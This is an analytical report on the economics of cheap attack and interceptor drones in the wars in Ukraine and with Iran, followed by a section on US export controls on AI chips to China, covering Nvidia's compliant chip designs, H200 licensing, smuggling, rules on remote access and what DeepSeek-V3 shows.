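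The Shahed attack drone spread in an unusual order, reaching insurgents before major powers. Houthi insurgents from Yemen were the first to use it, against Saudi Arabia in 2019, according to Bondar (2026), an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS. Russia received its first shipment from Iran in August 2022 and was using the drones in Ukraine a month later. It then made a $1.75 billion deal to build them itself, under the name Geran. China showed a copy at an air show in 2024. The United States, which had led the world in armed drones, first used its own copy, LUCAS, in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. *Iran armed Russia with Shaheds* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Iran now wants the Geran-5, Russia's jet-powered remake.

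FPV drones spread even faster. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPVs in 2025. It calls this a rise of 900 per cent, but 4.5 million is 900 times 5,000.

### What they cost

Outside estimates of the price of a Shahed drone vary widely. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, which covers the war up to December 2024, lists three early estimates. A British analyst who examined a captured drone in October 2022 put it at about $80,000, an Israeli missile expert said $20,000 to $30,000 in January 2023, and Forbes Ukraine used $50,000. CSIS settled on $35,000. In March 2026, Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran* gave a range of $20,000 to $50,000.

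Phenomenal World (2026) questioned why a drone built in Iran would cost as much as a similar American one. An academic in Tehran made inquiries for the magazine and reported a figure of about $4,000. Nobody has verified that figure, and it depends heavily on the exchange rate, but cheap Iranian labour makes a price below the usual range plausible. The figure is of little use for estimating the cost in Russia.

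Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) cites estimates that the newer jet-powered drones cost several times as much as the propeller models. UNN's *There will be more enemy jet-powered drones* relays a September 2026 report in The Economist that Russia had cut the cost to $70,000, partly by 3D-printing turbine parts. That would be only twice the CSIS figure for a propeller drone.

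Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) puts the cost of Russian strike drones used near the front at about $1,500 for the basic Molniya in May 2026 and up to $68,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet.

### How many get through

Ukraine's armed forces publish regular counts of the long-range drones they stop, by shooting them down or by jamming their navigation. The table gives the recent ones, with Zelensky's own figure for September:

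| Period in 2026 | Propeller drones stopped | Jet drones stopped | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | no separate figure | 57% | Kyiv Independent |
| October | 89% | 66% | UA.News |
| 1–10 November | 91% | 83% | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 22–28 November | 91%, including decoys | 77% | UNN |

The sources are Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones*, UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. A government at war has reasons to overstate the success of its defences, but wreckage and video of interceptions support the general picture.

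Other claims fall well outside these rates. A source in Ukraine's air defence told The Economist that crews may have shot down only about 30% of the jets in some attacks. In UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones*, the drone specialist Bohdan Dolintse says Ukraine stops 95 to 99% of conventional drones. Results vary a lot from night to night, so either figure could be right for a single attack without contradicting the monthly rates. But as a general rate, Dolintse's figure conflicts with the General Staff's 91%.

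Ukraine counted 7,947 Lancets and Molniyas at the front in the week from 29 October to 4 November and claimed to have brought down 7,225 (91%). Libertad Digital notes that these figures cover only one week and are not broken down by method or place.

The Gulf states have published less, but the United Arab Emirates reported on 2 March that Iran had already fired 174 ballistic missiles, 8 cruise missiles and 689 drones at the country. Horowitz and Kahn say that defenders shot down most of Iran's drones, but one drone attack killed six American service members, and others destroyed American radars.

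Launch counts also help check claims about production. Horowitz and Kahn cite a Russian aim of building up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day in 2026. In the last full week of November, Russia launched about 273 long-range drones of all types a day, including decoys, so the aim looks far off unless Russia is storing most of its output. For jet-powered drones, the Kyiv Independent reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia can build 3,000 a month, while Dolintse treats 3,000 as a year-end target that Russian industry may not reach.

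The October figures fit the higher estimate better. Ukraine stopped 4,859 of 6,473 drones, or 75%. If it stopped 66% of the jet drones and 89% of the others, about 61% of the drones must have been jets, or roughly 3,900 that month. Russia was either building more than 3,000 jet drones a month or using up a stockpile.

### The cost of a warhead that arrives

A drone that costs little but rarely arrives may be a poor bargain. If c is the price of one weapon and s the share that get through, then

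cost per arrival = c / s.

CSIS found that about 10% of Shaheds reached their targets. At $35,000 per drone, each one that got through cost $350,000. Russia's most cost-effective missile appeared to be the Kh-22, a bomber-launched cruise missile, which got through 94.6% of the time and cost about $1 million per target struck.

Per kilogram of payload that reaches its target, the Kh-22 missile costs Russia far less than the Shahed drone, so the drone is the better buy only where a small explosion is enough. The Kh-22 carries about 1,000 kg, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per kilogram delivered. CSIS gives the Shahed's payload as 40 kg in one place and 110 pounds (50 kg) in another, which works out at $8,750 or $7,000 per kilogram.

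The same calculation for 2026 requires a warhead weight for the jet-powered drones. *The Shahed Is Evolving*, by austereaero, cites a Ukrainian intelligence figure of about 90 kg for the Geran-5. The table applies the $70,000 price to that model, which is an assumption.

| Weapon and period | Unit cost | Share arriving | Cost per arrival | Cost per kg delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propeller Shahed, to December 2024 | $35,000 | 10% | $350,000 | $8,750 |
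| Kh-22 missile, to December 2024 | about $950,000 | 94.6% | about $1,000,000 | about $1,000 |
| Propeller Shahed, late November 2026 | $35,000 | 9% | $389,000 | $9,700 |
| Jet drone, September 2026 | $70,000 | 43% | $163,000 | $1,800 |
| Jet drone, late November 2026 | $70,000 | 22.6% | $310,000 | $3,400 |

In September a jet drone cost twice as much as a propeller drone but far less per target hit. By late November, Ukraine's defences had removed most of that advantage. If a jet drone actually costs $140,000, its November cost per hit doubles to about $620,000, and the propeller drone is cheaper again.

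These results depend more on the interception rate than on the disputed price. Even at $80,000, a Shahed that gets through 10% of the time costs $800,000 per arrival, less than the missile. But at $35,000, once defenders stop 96.5% of the Shaheds, each arrival costs $1 million, the same as the missile. If Dolintse's 99% were the normal rate, each arrival would cost $3.5 million and Russia would do better to buy missiles.

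The calculation leaves out two things that favour the drone. Russia launches many cheap decoys, which CSIS could not separate from real Shaheds, so more than 10% of the real ones may get through. Drones that never arrive also distract radar crews and use up ammunition, which helps the missiles that follow them.

If 9% of front-line drones arrive, each arrival costs about $17,000 with a Molniya and about $750,000 with a Lancet. This assumes that both types get through equally often, which is unlikely.

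### The defender's bill

Firing a $4 million Patriot missile at a $35,000 drone costs the defender more than a hundred times what the attacker spent. Supply is as serious a problem as price. Lockheed built only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, and Iran fired more drones than that at the Emirates in the war's first days. Zelensky said on 5 March that Middle Eastern forces had used more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had since 2022.

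Ukraine never had enough Patriots to use them this way, so it developed small interceptor drones. Bondar, quoted in NDTV's *600 Km Per Hour Drones Launched In Waves*, says they cost $1,400 to $3,000 each. Oleksandr Kamyshin, a Ukrainian official quoted in Washington Examiner's *Ukraine shows how to defeat Iranian drones*, puts the price below $5,000, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) lists some at $15,000.

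Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 Shaheds at a cost of $35 million and the defender stops 900. The comparison below assumes that the two missile systems need only one shot per kill, which overstates their effectiveness, and that interceptor drones hit 70% of the time.

| Interceptor | Price per shot | Cost of stopping 900 drones | Compared with the attacker's $35 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
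| Patriot | $4,000,000 | $3.6 billion | 103 times |
| Coyote, a small American interceptor | $125,000 | $112.5 million | 3.2 times |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000 | $3.9 million | about one-ninth |

The 70% figure comes from Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor. The group claims in Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses* to have raised its success rate from 70% to 90% since autumn 2025. Even if the true rate were 30%, the defender would spend only $9 million. That amount excludes the cost of the radars, acoustic sensors and crews that find the drones, but Ukraine needs those whichever weapon it fires.

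By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, according to Just Security. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) puts Russia's attack drone launches over the winter at nearly 19,000, or about 210 a day. If that total is right, Ukraine had enough interceptors to send several at each attack drone. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credited interceptor drones with more than 70% of Shahed kills around Kyiv in February, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Could Shield the Middle East from Iranian Shaheds*. Ukraine has since begun selling its methods abroad, and in May 2026 it was pursuing about 20 export contracts in the Middle East and elsewhere, according to Livingstone's *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (2026).

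Russia turned to jets because these defences worked. Most of the interceptors could fly at 250 to 300 km/h, fast enough to catch a propeller drone but not a Geran-5 at up to 600 km/h, so Ukraine had to use aircraft and scarce missiles instead. Ukraine stopped 57% of jets in September and around 80% in November, which contradicts Vladimir Putin's claim that it has no antidote, but the General Staff does not say what the improvement cost. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's claim that Moscow has set aside $12 billion for jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. Building 3,000 jets a month at $70,000 each would take only $2.5 billion of that in a year.

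Comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of a drone also ignores the value of what the drone would have destroyed. A $1 million missile is worth firing if it saves a power station. Ukraine's economy minister, Oleksandr Kravchenko, estimates that air-raid alerts alone cost $45 million for each hour that businesses close, so a drone can do harm before anyone knows whether it will reach its target.

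### What onboard AI adds

Most of these drones depend on radio, either to receive satellite navigation signals or to carry a pilot's commands, and defenders can jam both. A Ukrainian air force official said in early 2026 that jamming neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks, according to Bondar's team. An FPV drone is most vulnerable to jamming in its last seconds, when it flies low and close to the enemy's jammers.

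Software on the drone can navigate by recognising the ground below. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes one such system, tested in Ukraine, that lets a drone continue its mission with every radio and satellite link jammed. Software can also track a target that a person has already chosen, so that the drone can finish its attack after the video link fails. Ukraine's interceptors use a version of this. Meduza reports that machine vision guides them in the final stage of flight, so operators need less skill.

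The hardware cannot be very expensive. Interceptors with a camera and an onboard computer belong to a class of drones that sell for $1,400 to $3,000 complete, so the computer must cost a good deal less than that. Whether it pays for itself depends on how much it improves the hit rate. If a module costs m, and raises the share of hits from s to s', it lowers the cost per hit when

s' / s > 1 + m / c.

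Adding a $300 module to a $1,500 drone would lower the cost per hit only if it raised the hit rate by more than a fifth, for example from 20% to above 24%. On a $500 drone, the hit rate would need to rise from 20% to above 32%.

There is little independent evidence that real modules meet this standard. Developers publish most of the success rates, which rarely separate the software's effect from other factors. Wild Hornets, for example, credits its improvement to more experienced pilots and radar teams and to better ground control systems. Ukraine's national interception figures combine every method of defence. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want this software, and the software's use in ordinary interceptors suggests that it works well enough to be worth fitting, but neither fact shows how often drones using it hit their targets.

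Choosing a target without human help is harder than staying locked on one. Mauro Gilli, who teaches military technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, discussed the problem in an Adnkronos interview, *Droni Iran fermano caccia USA*. CNN had reported that an American pilot shot down over Iran described a formation of drones moving in step. Gilli said that swarms were nothing new, and that the hard part would be to detect a jet, identify it as hostile and not an airliner, and track it long enough to attack, which takes good sensors and a library of aircraft signatures. In January 2026, Bateman and Feldstein were still asking in *Every War Is Now a Drone War* why full autonomy had not arrived.

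### What cheap drones have replaced

Cheap drones have replaced cruise missiles for a large share of strikes on fixed, unprotected targets. The basic Shahed has no camera or seeker, so it can only fly to coordinates. Later versions have a radio link that lets an operator change the route in flight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) objects to calling long-range drones cheap cruise missiles, because a person can watch through the drone's camera and redirect it. That objection fits the later versions much better than the basic Shahed.

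At shorter range, drones do much of what guided artillery shells did, and they have taken on part of the job of attack aircraft. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* describes Russian FPV drones and similar weapons attacking roads, depots and other supply targets behind the Ukrainian front from early 2025. Air forces call this battlefield air interdiction, which used to require aircraft that could survive over enemy territory.

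Cheap drones still cannot destroy heavy and hardened targets. In June 2025 the United States attacked Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow with bombs weighing about 13,600 kg each. It would take 340 Shaheds to carry the weight of one of these bombs, and their small explosions on the mountainside would not reach the centrifuges. Russia also still uses heavier weapons alongside its drones, including 738 missiles and over 14,670 guided bombs during the winter of 2025–26, according to Zelensky's figures.

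Cheap drones also haven't given armies control of the air. Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst, argued in Foreign Affairs that small drones matter so much in Ukraine partly because neither side has air superiority or can manoeuvre large armoured forces. An army with both advantages might need fewer drones.

### Precise mass or organisation?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the new pattern of using cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons in large numbers "precise mass". He argues that commercial manufacturing, AI and satellite guidance have put precision strikes within reach of "almost any state or militant group", as quoted in GPS World's *Drones at war*. This is a change from his view a decade earlier, when he, Kreps and Fuhrmann judged in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely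 win wars between states because air defences could shoot them down.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli have been more consistent. In *The diffusion of drone warfare* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016), they questioned the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. They argued that a country needs the industry to design and build a drone, the organisation to use it and the infrastructure to support it. In their own summary, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, they predicted that drone strikes "would still not proliferate". They and three co-authors later examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and concluded that drones were vulnerable to air defence and jamming and depended on expensive supporting systems and trained people (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022).

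The 2022 article was about medium-altitude drones, which are reusable and weigh more than 600 kg, and the war in Ukraine showed that it was largely right about them. Ukraine lost nearly all its Turkish Bayraktars within months, and Russia mostly gave up on its own equivalents, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026). But armies then switched to expendable drones, and vulnerability matters much less when a weapon costs $35,000 and isn't meant to return. The 2016 prediction about proliferation has failed, since states and armed groups now carry out drone attacks in Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and the Gulf.

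The evidence better supports the argument about organisation. Russia got results by building two competing Shahed production lines, testing changes in combat and putting the successful ones into production within weeks, not simply by owning the drones. Bondar thinks this capacity to keep adapting now matters more than starting with the best design. On the Ukrainian side, Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) concluded from interviews that results came from a network of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools. Some of the best evidence comes from defence. The Gulf states could buy Patriots that Ukraine could not afford, yet FPRI describes much footage of Shaheds breaking through Gulf defences, something it calls relatively rare in Ukraine. Footage cannot show how often Shaheds get through, but the difference is hard to explain by equipment alone.

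Any advantage from organisation may be short-lived between two capable armies. Ukraine crippled Russia's reconnaissance in the summer of 2024 by hunting its drones with other drones. Russia had mastered the same method by April 2025, and by the following winter Ukrainian forces on parts of the front were losing their reconnaissance, according to Militarnyi's *The Battle for the “Small Sky”*.

Armed groups are the hardest case for both sides of the dispute. The Houthis had Shahed-type drones three years before Russia did, which supports Horowitz's position. But Iran supplied them, which supports the Gillis' position, because a group backed by a state does not need its own industry. *Moving Targets*, a 2025 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that extremists could adopt everything from grenade-dropping quadcopters to long-range drones. The quadcopters are the easiest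 of these to get because anyone can buy them.

Horowitz is therefore right that many actors can carry out a precise strike, and the Gillis are right that few can keep up thousands of them against a defender who adapts. A single successful attack on a refinery or an airport may be all that an armed group wants, and the Gillis' constraints do little to prevent one. Those constraints still matter a great deal in a war between states. Cheap guidance produced both the access effect, by letting the Houthis reach Saudi Arabia, and the performance effect, by letting Russia launch more than 6,000 drones in a month.

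### Sanctions on parts

Investigators take apart crashed drones to learn what they contain. CSIS cites a study that traced over 80% of the critical circuit boards and guidance systems in Shaheds to Western suppliers, often through intermediaries that evaded sanctions, many of them linked to China. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 still contain Western parts, according to the Kyiv Independent.

Wreckage also shows how Russia reduced its reliance on Iranian parts. The first Gerans used a copy of a German engine, supplied by an Iranian company under American and EU sanctions. According to Bondar, the factory in Izhevsk switched to Chinese copies of the same engine and replaced the Iranian navigation equipment with Russian units. The jet-powered Gerans first used a small Chinese turbojet.

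Sanctions did not stop production, which grew enormously while they were in force, but they may have raised prices or forced Russia to spend time on redesign. It is impossible to tell from recovered parts, which show what reached the factory but not which shipments failed or what smugglers charged. Some of the substitutions would also have made sense without sanctions, since Russia had its own reasons to stop depending on Iran.

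China now has more influence over the supply than any Western government, because its new export licences cover the kind of small turbojet the jet drones need most. That influence may also weaken if Russia can 3D-print more of the engine at home.

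## United States export controls on AI chips

Sanctions on drone parts are easy to evade because so many companies make and resell the parts. AI chips are easier to control because Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. In October 2022 the United States used this concentration to block exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.

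In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses US exports, created a new category for advanced chips and made refusal the default for most applications to send them to China. It wanted to deny China the computing power for designing nuclear and other weapons, analysing intelligence and running mass surveillance (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022).

### What the 2022 rule measured

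A chip fell into the new category only if it met two thresholds. One was a score of 4,800 for processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. In later rules, BIS calls this score total processing performance, or TPP.

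The other threshold applied to the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It was set at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), exactly the A100's speed.

Connection speed matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to swap intermediate results at every step of training and sit idle while they wait for data. For example, a step might take 0.8 seconds of calculation and 0.2 seconds of waiting when the links run at 900 GB/s. At 400 GB/s, the waiting would grow to 0.45 seconds and the whole step would take 1.25 seconds instead of 1. A program that needs only one chip would not slow down, so the second line exempted chips that were fast but badly suited to large clusters.

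The same example shows why the threshold was weak. Cutting the links' speed by more than half made training take only a quarter longer, and engineers can avoid some of that delay by scheduling calculations during the transfers.

### The A800 and H800

About a month after the rule, Nvidia had a new chip for China, the A800, which was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same to the newer H100 and called the result the H800. The table gives approximate figures for these chips and their successors. Performance density, in the fourth column, became part of the rules in 2023.

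| Chip | Performance (TPP) | Link speed, GB/s | Performance density | Sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Barred October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Barred October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
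| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Case by case since January 2026 |

Chinese companies could therefore buy the full arithmetic power of Nvidia's best chip for much of 2023. Nvidia designed the H800 to fit within the export limits, and did so much more successfully than the builders of treaty cruisers, who had to give up armour to stay under 10,000 tons.

In October 2023 the bureau stopped using link speed to identify restricted chips. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold of 4,800 or a new threshold for performance density (BIS, 2023). Officials said the density threshold would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Both chips also score above 4,800, so dropping the link-speed test was enough to restrict them. That change also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card. By the end of the year, Nvidia was selling Chinese gamers a version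 that scored just below 4,800.

### Performance density

The density line was for smaller chips. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres:

density = TPP / area.

A chip with a TPP of 16,000 and an area of 800 mm², close to an H100, has a density of 20. If a designer divided it into ten chips of 80 mm², each would have a TPP of 1,600, far below 4,800. Under a performance limit alone, a buyer could import all ten and connect them to match the large chip, except for the speed lost to the extra connections. But dividing the chip doesn't change its density, since 1,600 / 80 is also 20.

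The 2023 rule put a chip in the most restricted group if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92, so all ten pieces would need a licence. Eleven smaller pieces would each fall just below 1,600 and would not need one. The bureau needed a minimum TPP to avoid requiring licences for ordinary electronics. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes a second, less restricted group for less powerful chips that could still train large AI systems. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 belonged to that group if its density was 3.2 or more.

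Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP of about 2,370 is 1% below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. Nvidia used a piece of silicon as large as the H100's and left most of its arithmetic power switched off. A buyer needs about 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. At the reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each, those H20s would cost $80,000 to $100,000, against roughly $25,000 for the H100. Buyers could therefore still combine H20s to match an H100's TPP, but the density limit made this three or four times as expensive.

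The H20 was much better at running models than its score suggests. Nvidia restored the full 900 GB/s links, since the rule no longer counted them, and gave the chip faster memory than the H100. A chip reads a model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic for running models. Neither number in the 2023 rule measured memory speed. The bureau put controls on the fast memory itself in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes, but they covered only memory sold separately.

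### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, although the chip met every published limit. The government reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Officials had set the limits to fit products they wanted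 to allow, much as their predecessors did in 2002 with a 32-processor server.

The conditions were stricter than for those servers. A chip's maker can ship at most half as many to China as it ships to American customers for domestic use. An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and buyers must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Because the chips enter the country on their way to China, the United States government can charge a 25% import tariff on them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, argued in a statement from BIS (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

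On 14 July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His count included Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August China let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first deliveries under its own import licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

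The numbers became public in November. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, report licensing data released by a House committee:

| | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia and AMD asked to export to China | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | nearly 880,000 |
| Requested for Alibaba | about 950,000 |
| Approved for Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Approved for Tencent | 150,000 |

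Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed chip sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Bloomberg attributes all of it to the H200, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the figure covers every licensed chip of that generation. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them.

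The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, several times what Nvidia had booked. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

By early December 2026, American rules allowed H200 exports to China case by case, but China was keeping most of the chips out and Nvidia had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, says China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

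### Smuggling and the agency that polices it

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally, which makes it hard to judge how well the controls work. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

The known prosecutions vary widely in size. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas unsealed a case in which they said the defendants had exported or tried to export $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* instead describes all of these chips as seized. At $25,000 each, $160 million comes to about 6,400 chips, less than 5% of the estimate for 2024. Earlier in 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three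 people tied to the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion of AI servers sold to a Southeast Asian company for diversion to China. At $25,000 a chip that would be 100,000 chips, not far below the median estimate for 2024, but the true number must be lower because the price of a server also covers other parts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to enforce the controls. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* calls it "chronically underfunded and understaffed". Its fiscal 2024 budget of about $191 million covered every kind of sensitive civilian technology, and it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia. Burga suggests letting companies export more chips to less trusted countries if the chips can report roughly where they are, which would give the bureau some idea of where to look for violations.

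The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed employees to approve H200 sales faster. According to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*, the New York Times found an empty building at the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, near Beijing. The empty building doesn't prove that chips were diverted, but it suggests that the review was not very thorough.

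### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time in a data centre in another country. For years this appeared to be legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and much of the computing power served Chinese customers.

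The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau fears diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

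"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. This threshold applies to the combined TPP of many chips, whereas the earlier ones applied to each chip, and it covers data centres linked to work as one, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It therefore addresses the combining of chips more directly than the performance density threshold does. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule repeals, would also have capped totals, by company and by country.

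The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the change might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. At $25,000 a chip, that would buy 1.8 to 2.5 million H100s. The real number of chips must be lower, because newer ones cost more and the revenue includes other equipment. Some of the loss would come from the new country licences, so the forecast is only a rough guide to how much Chinese companies rent. Even so, they have probably obtained far more computing power through rental than through smuggling.

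The bureau now says that its October 2023 rule already prohibited this. That claim is hard to accept, given its earlier advice and its support for a bill that would give it power over remote access.

### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models of the time on many tests. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which were designed to be worse than H100s. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a comparable model, needed about 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, roughly eleven times as many.

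Many people concluded that the controls had failed, because if better methods can make up for a factor of eleven, leaving China with fewer or somewhat slower chips won't keep it from building strong models. DeepSeek's run took about 57 days on 2,048 H800s and cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Even the 750 or so chips that a data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence could repeat the run in about five months.

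The other reading depends on when DeepSeek bought its chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and a company can keep using old chips for years. The H800 had the same arithmetic performance as the H100, and the 2022 rule had reduced only its link speed. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower links, for example by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 threshold was set in the wrong place, but much weaker evidence about the 2023 threshold, which did not stop DeepSeek from getting its H800s because they were bought before it took effect.

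The comparison with Llama also overstates what DeepSeek achieved under the export controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Meta could have chosen a similar design. The 2.788 million hours cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about 24 times as many as it used for V3.

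Those experiments are the basis of Josephson's argument that controls slow progress without stopping it. He and his colleagues sorted improvements in AI methods into those that help at any scale and those that pay off only with a lot of compute. Together, three improvements of the first kind cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 in a small test. The second kind, above all the transformer design behind today's language models, has brought gains of 10 to 50 times. DeepSeek's most important methods were also of the second kind. A laboratory with few chips will find it harder to discover and check such methods. However, the test model had only 165 million parameters. Josephson also notes Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments.

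DeepSeek's account supports the second reading. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, the company attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to having less training compute than its leading rivals. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could use theirs for research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking them within three to five years at no more than 20%.

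Companies that are behind have a reason to blame their equipment. But the licensing data point the same way, since nobody applies to ship 950,000 chips to a company that has enough. (A buyer that expects cuts may ask for more than it wants, so the shortage was probably smaller than the application.)

### A smaller stock against a stronger competitor

The best argument for the controls is that they limit the total number of chips in China. A single training run is a poor test of them because a determined company can always concentrate its chips on one run. That leaves fewer chips for experiments and the next model, and serving customers takes up more. A shortage would cause slow service, high prices and delayed research before it affected benchmark scores. Lin described a similar situation.

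The performance effect also helps the leaders. Meta and OpenAI could read DeepSeek's paper and apply the same methods to many more chips, so an efficient Chinese laboratory may still lag an equally efficient American one. (How far Chinese open-weight models actually lag is a question for a later section.)

James Lewis argues the opposite in an article for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. He says the 1990s limits on computer exports failed because buyers combined weaker chips and officials had to keep revising the threshold. He also says the limits encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He expects the current controls on AI chips to have the same results.

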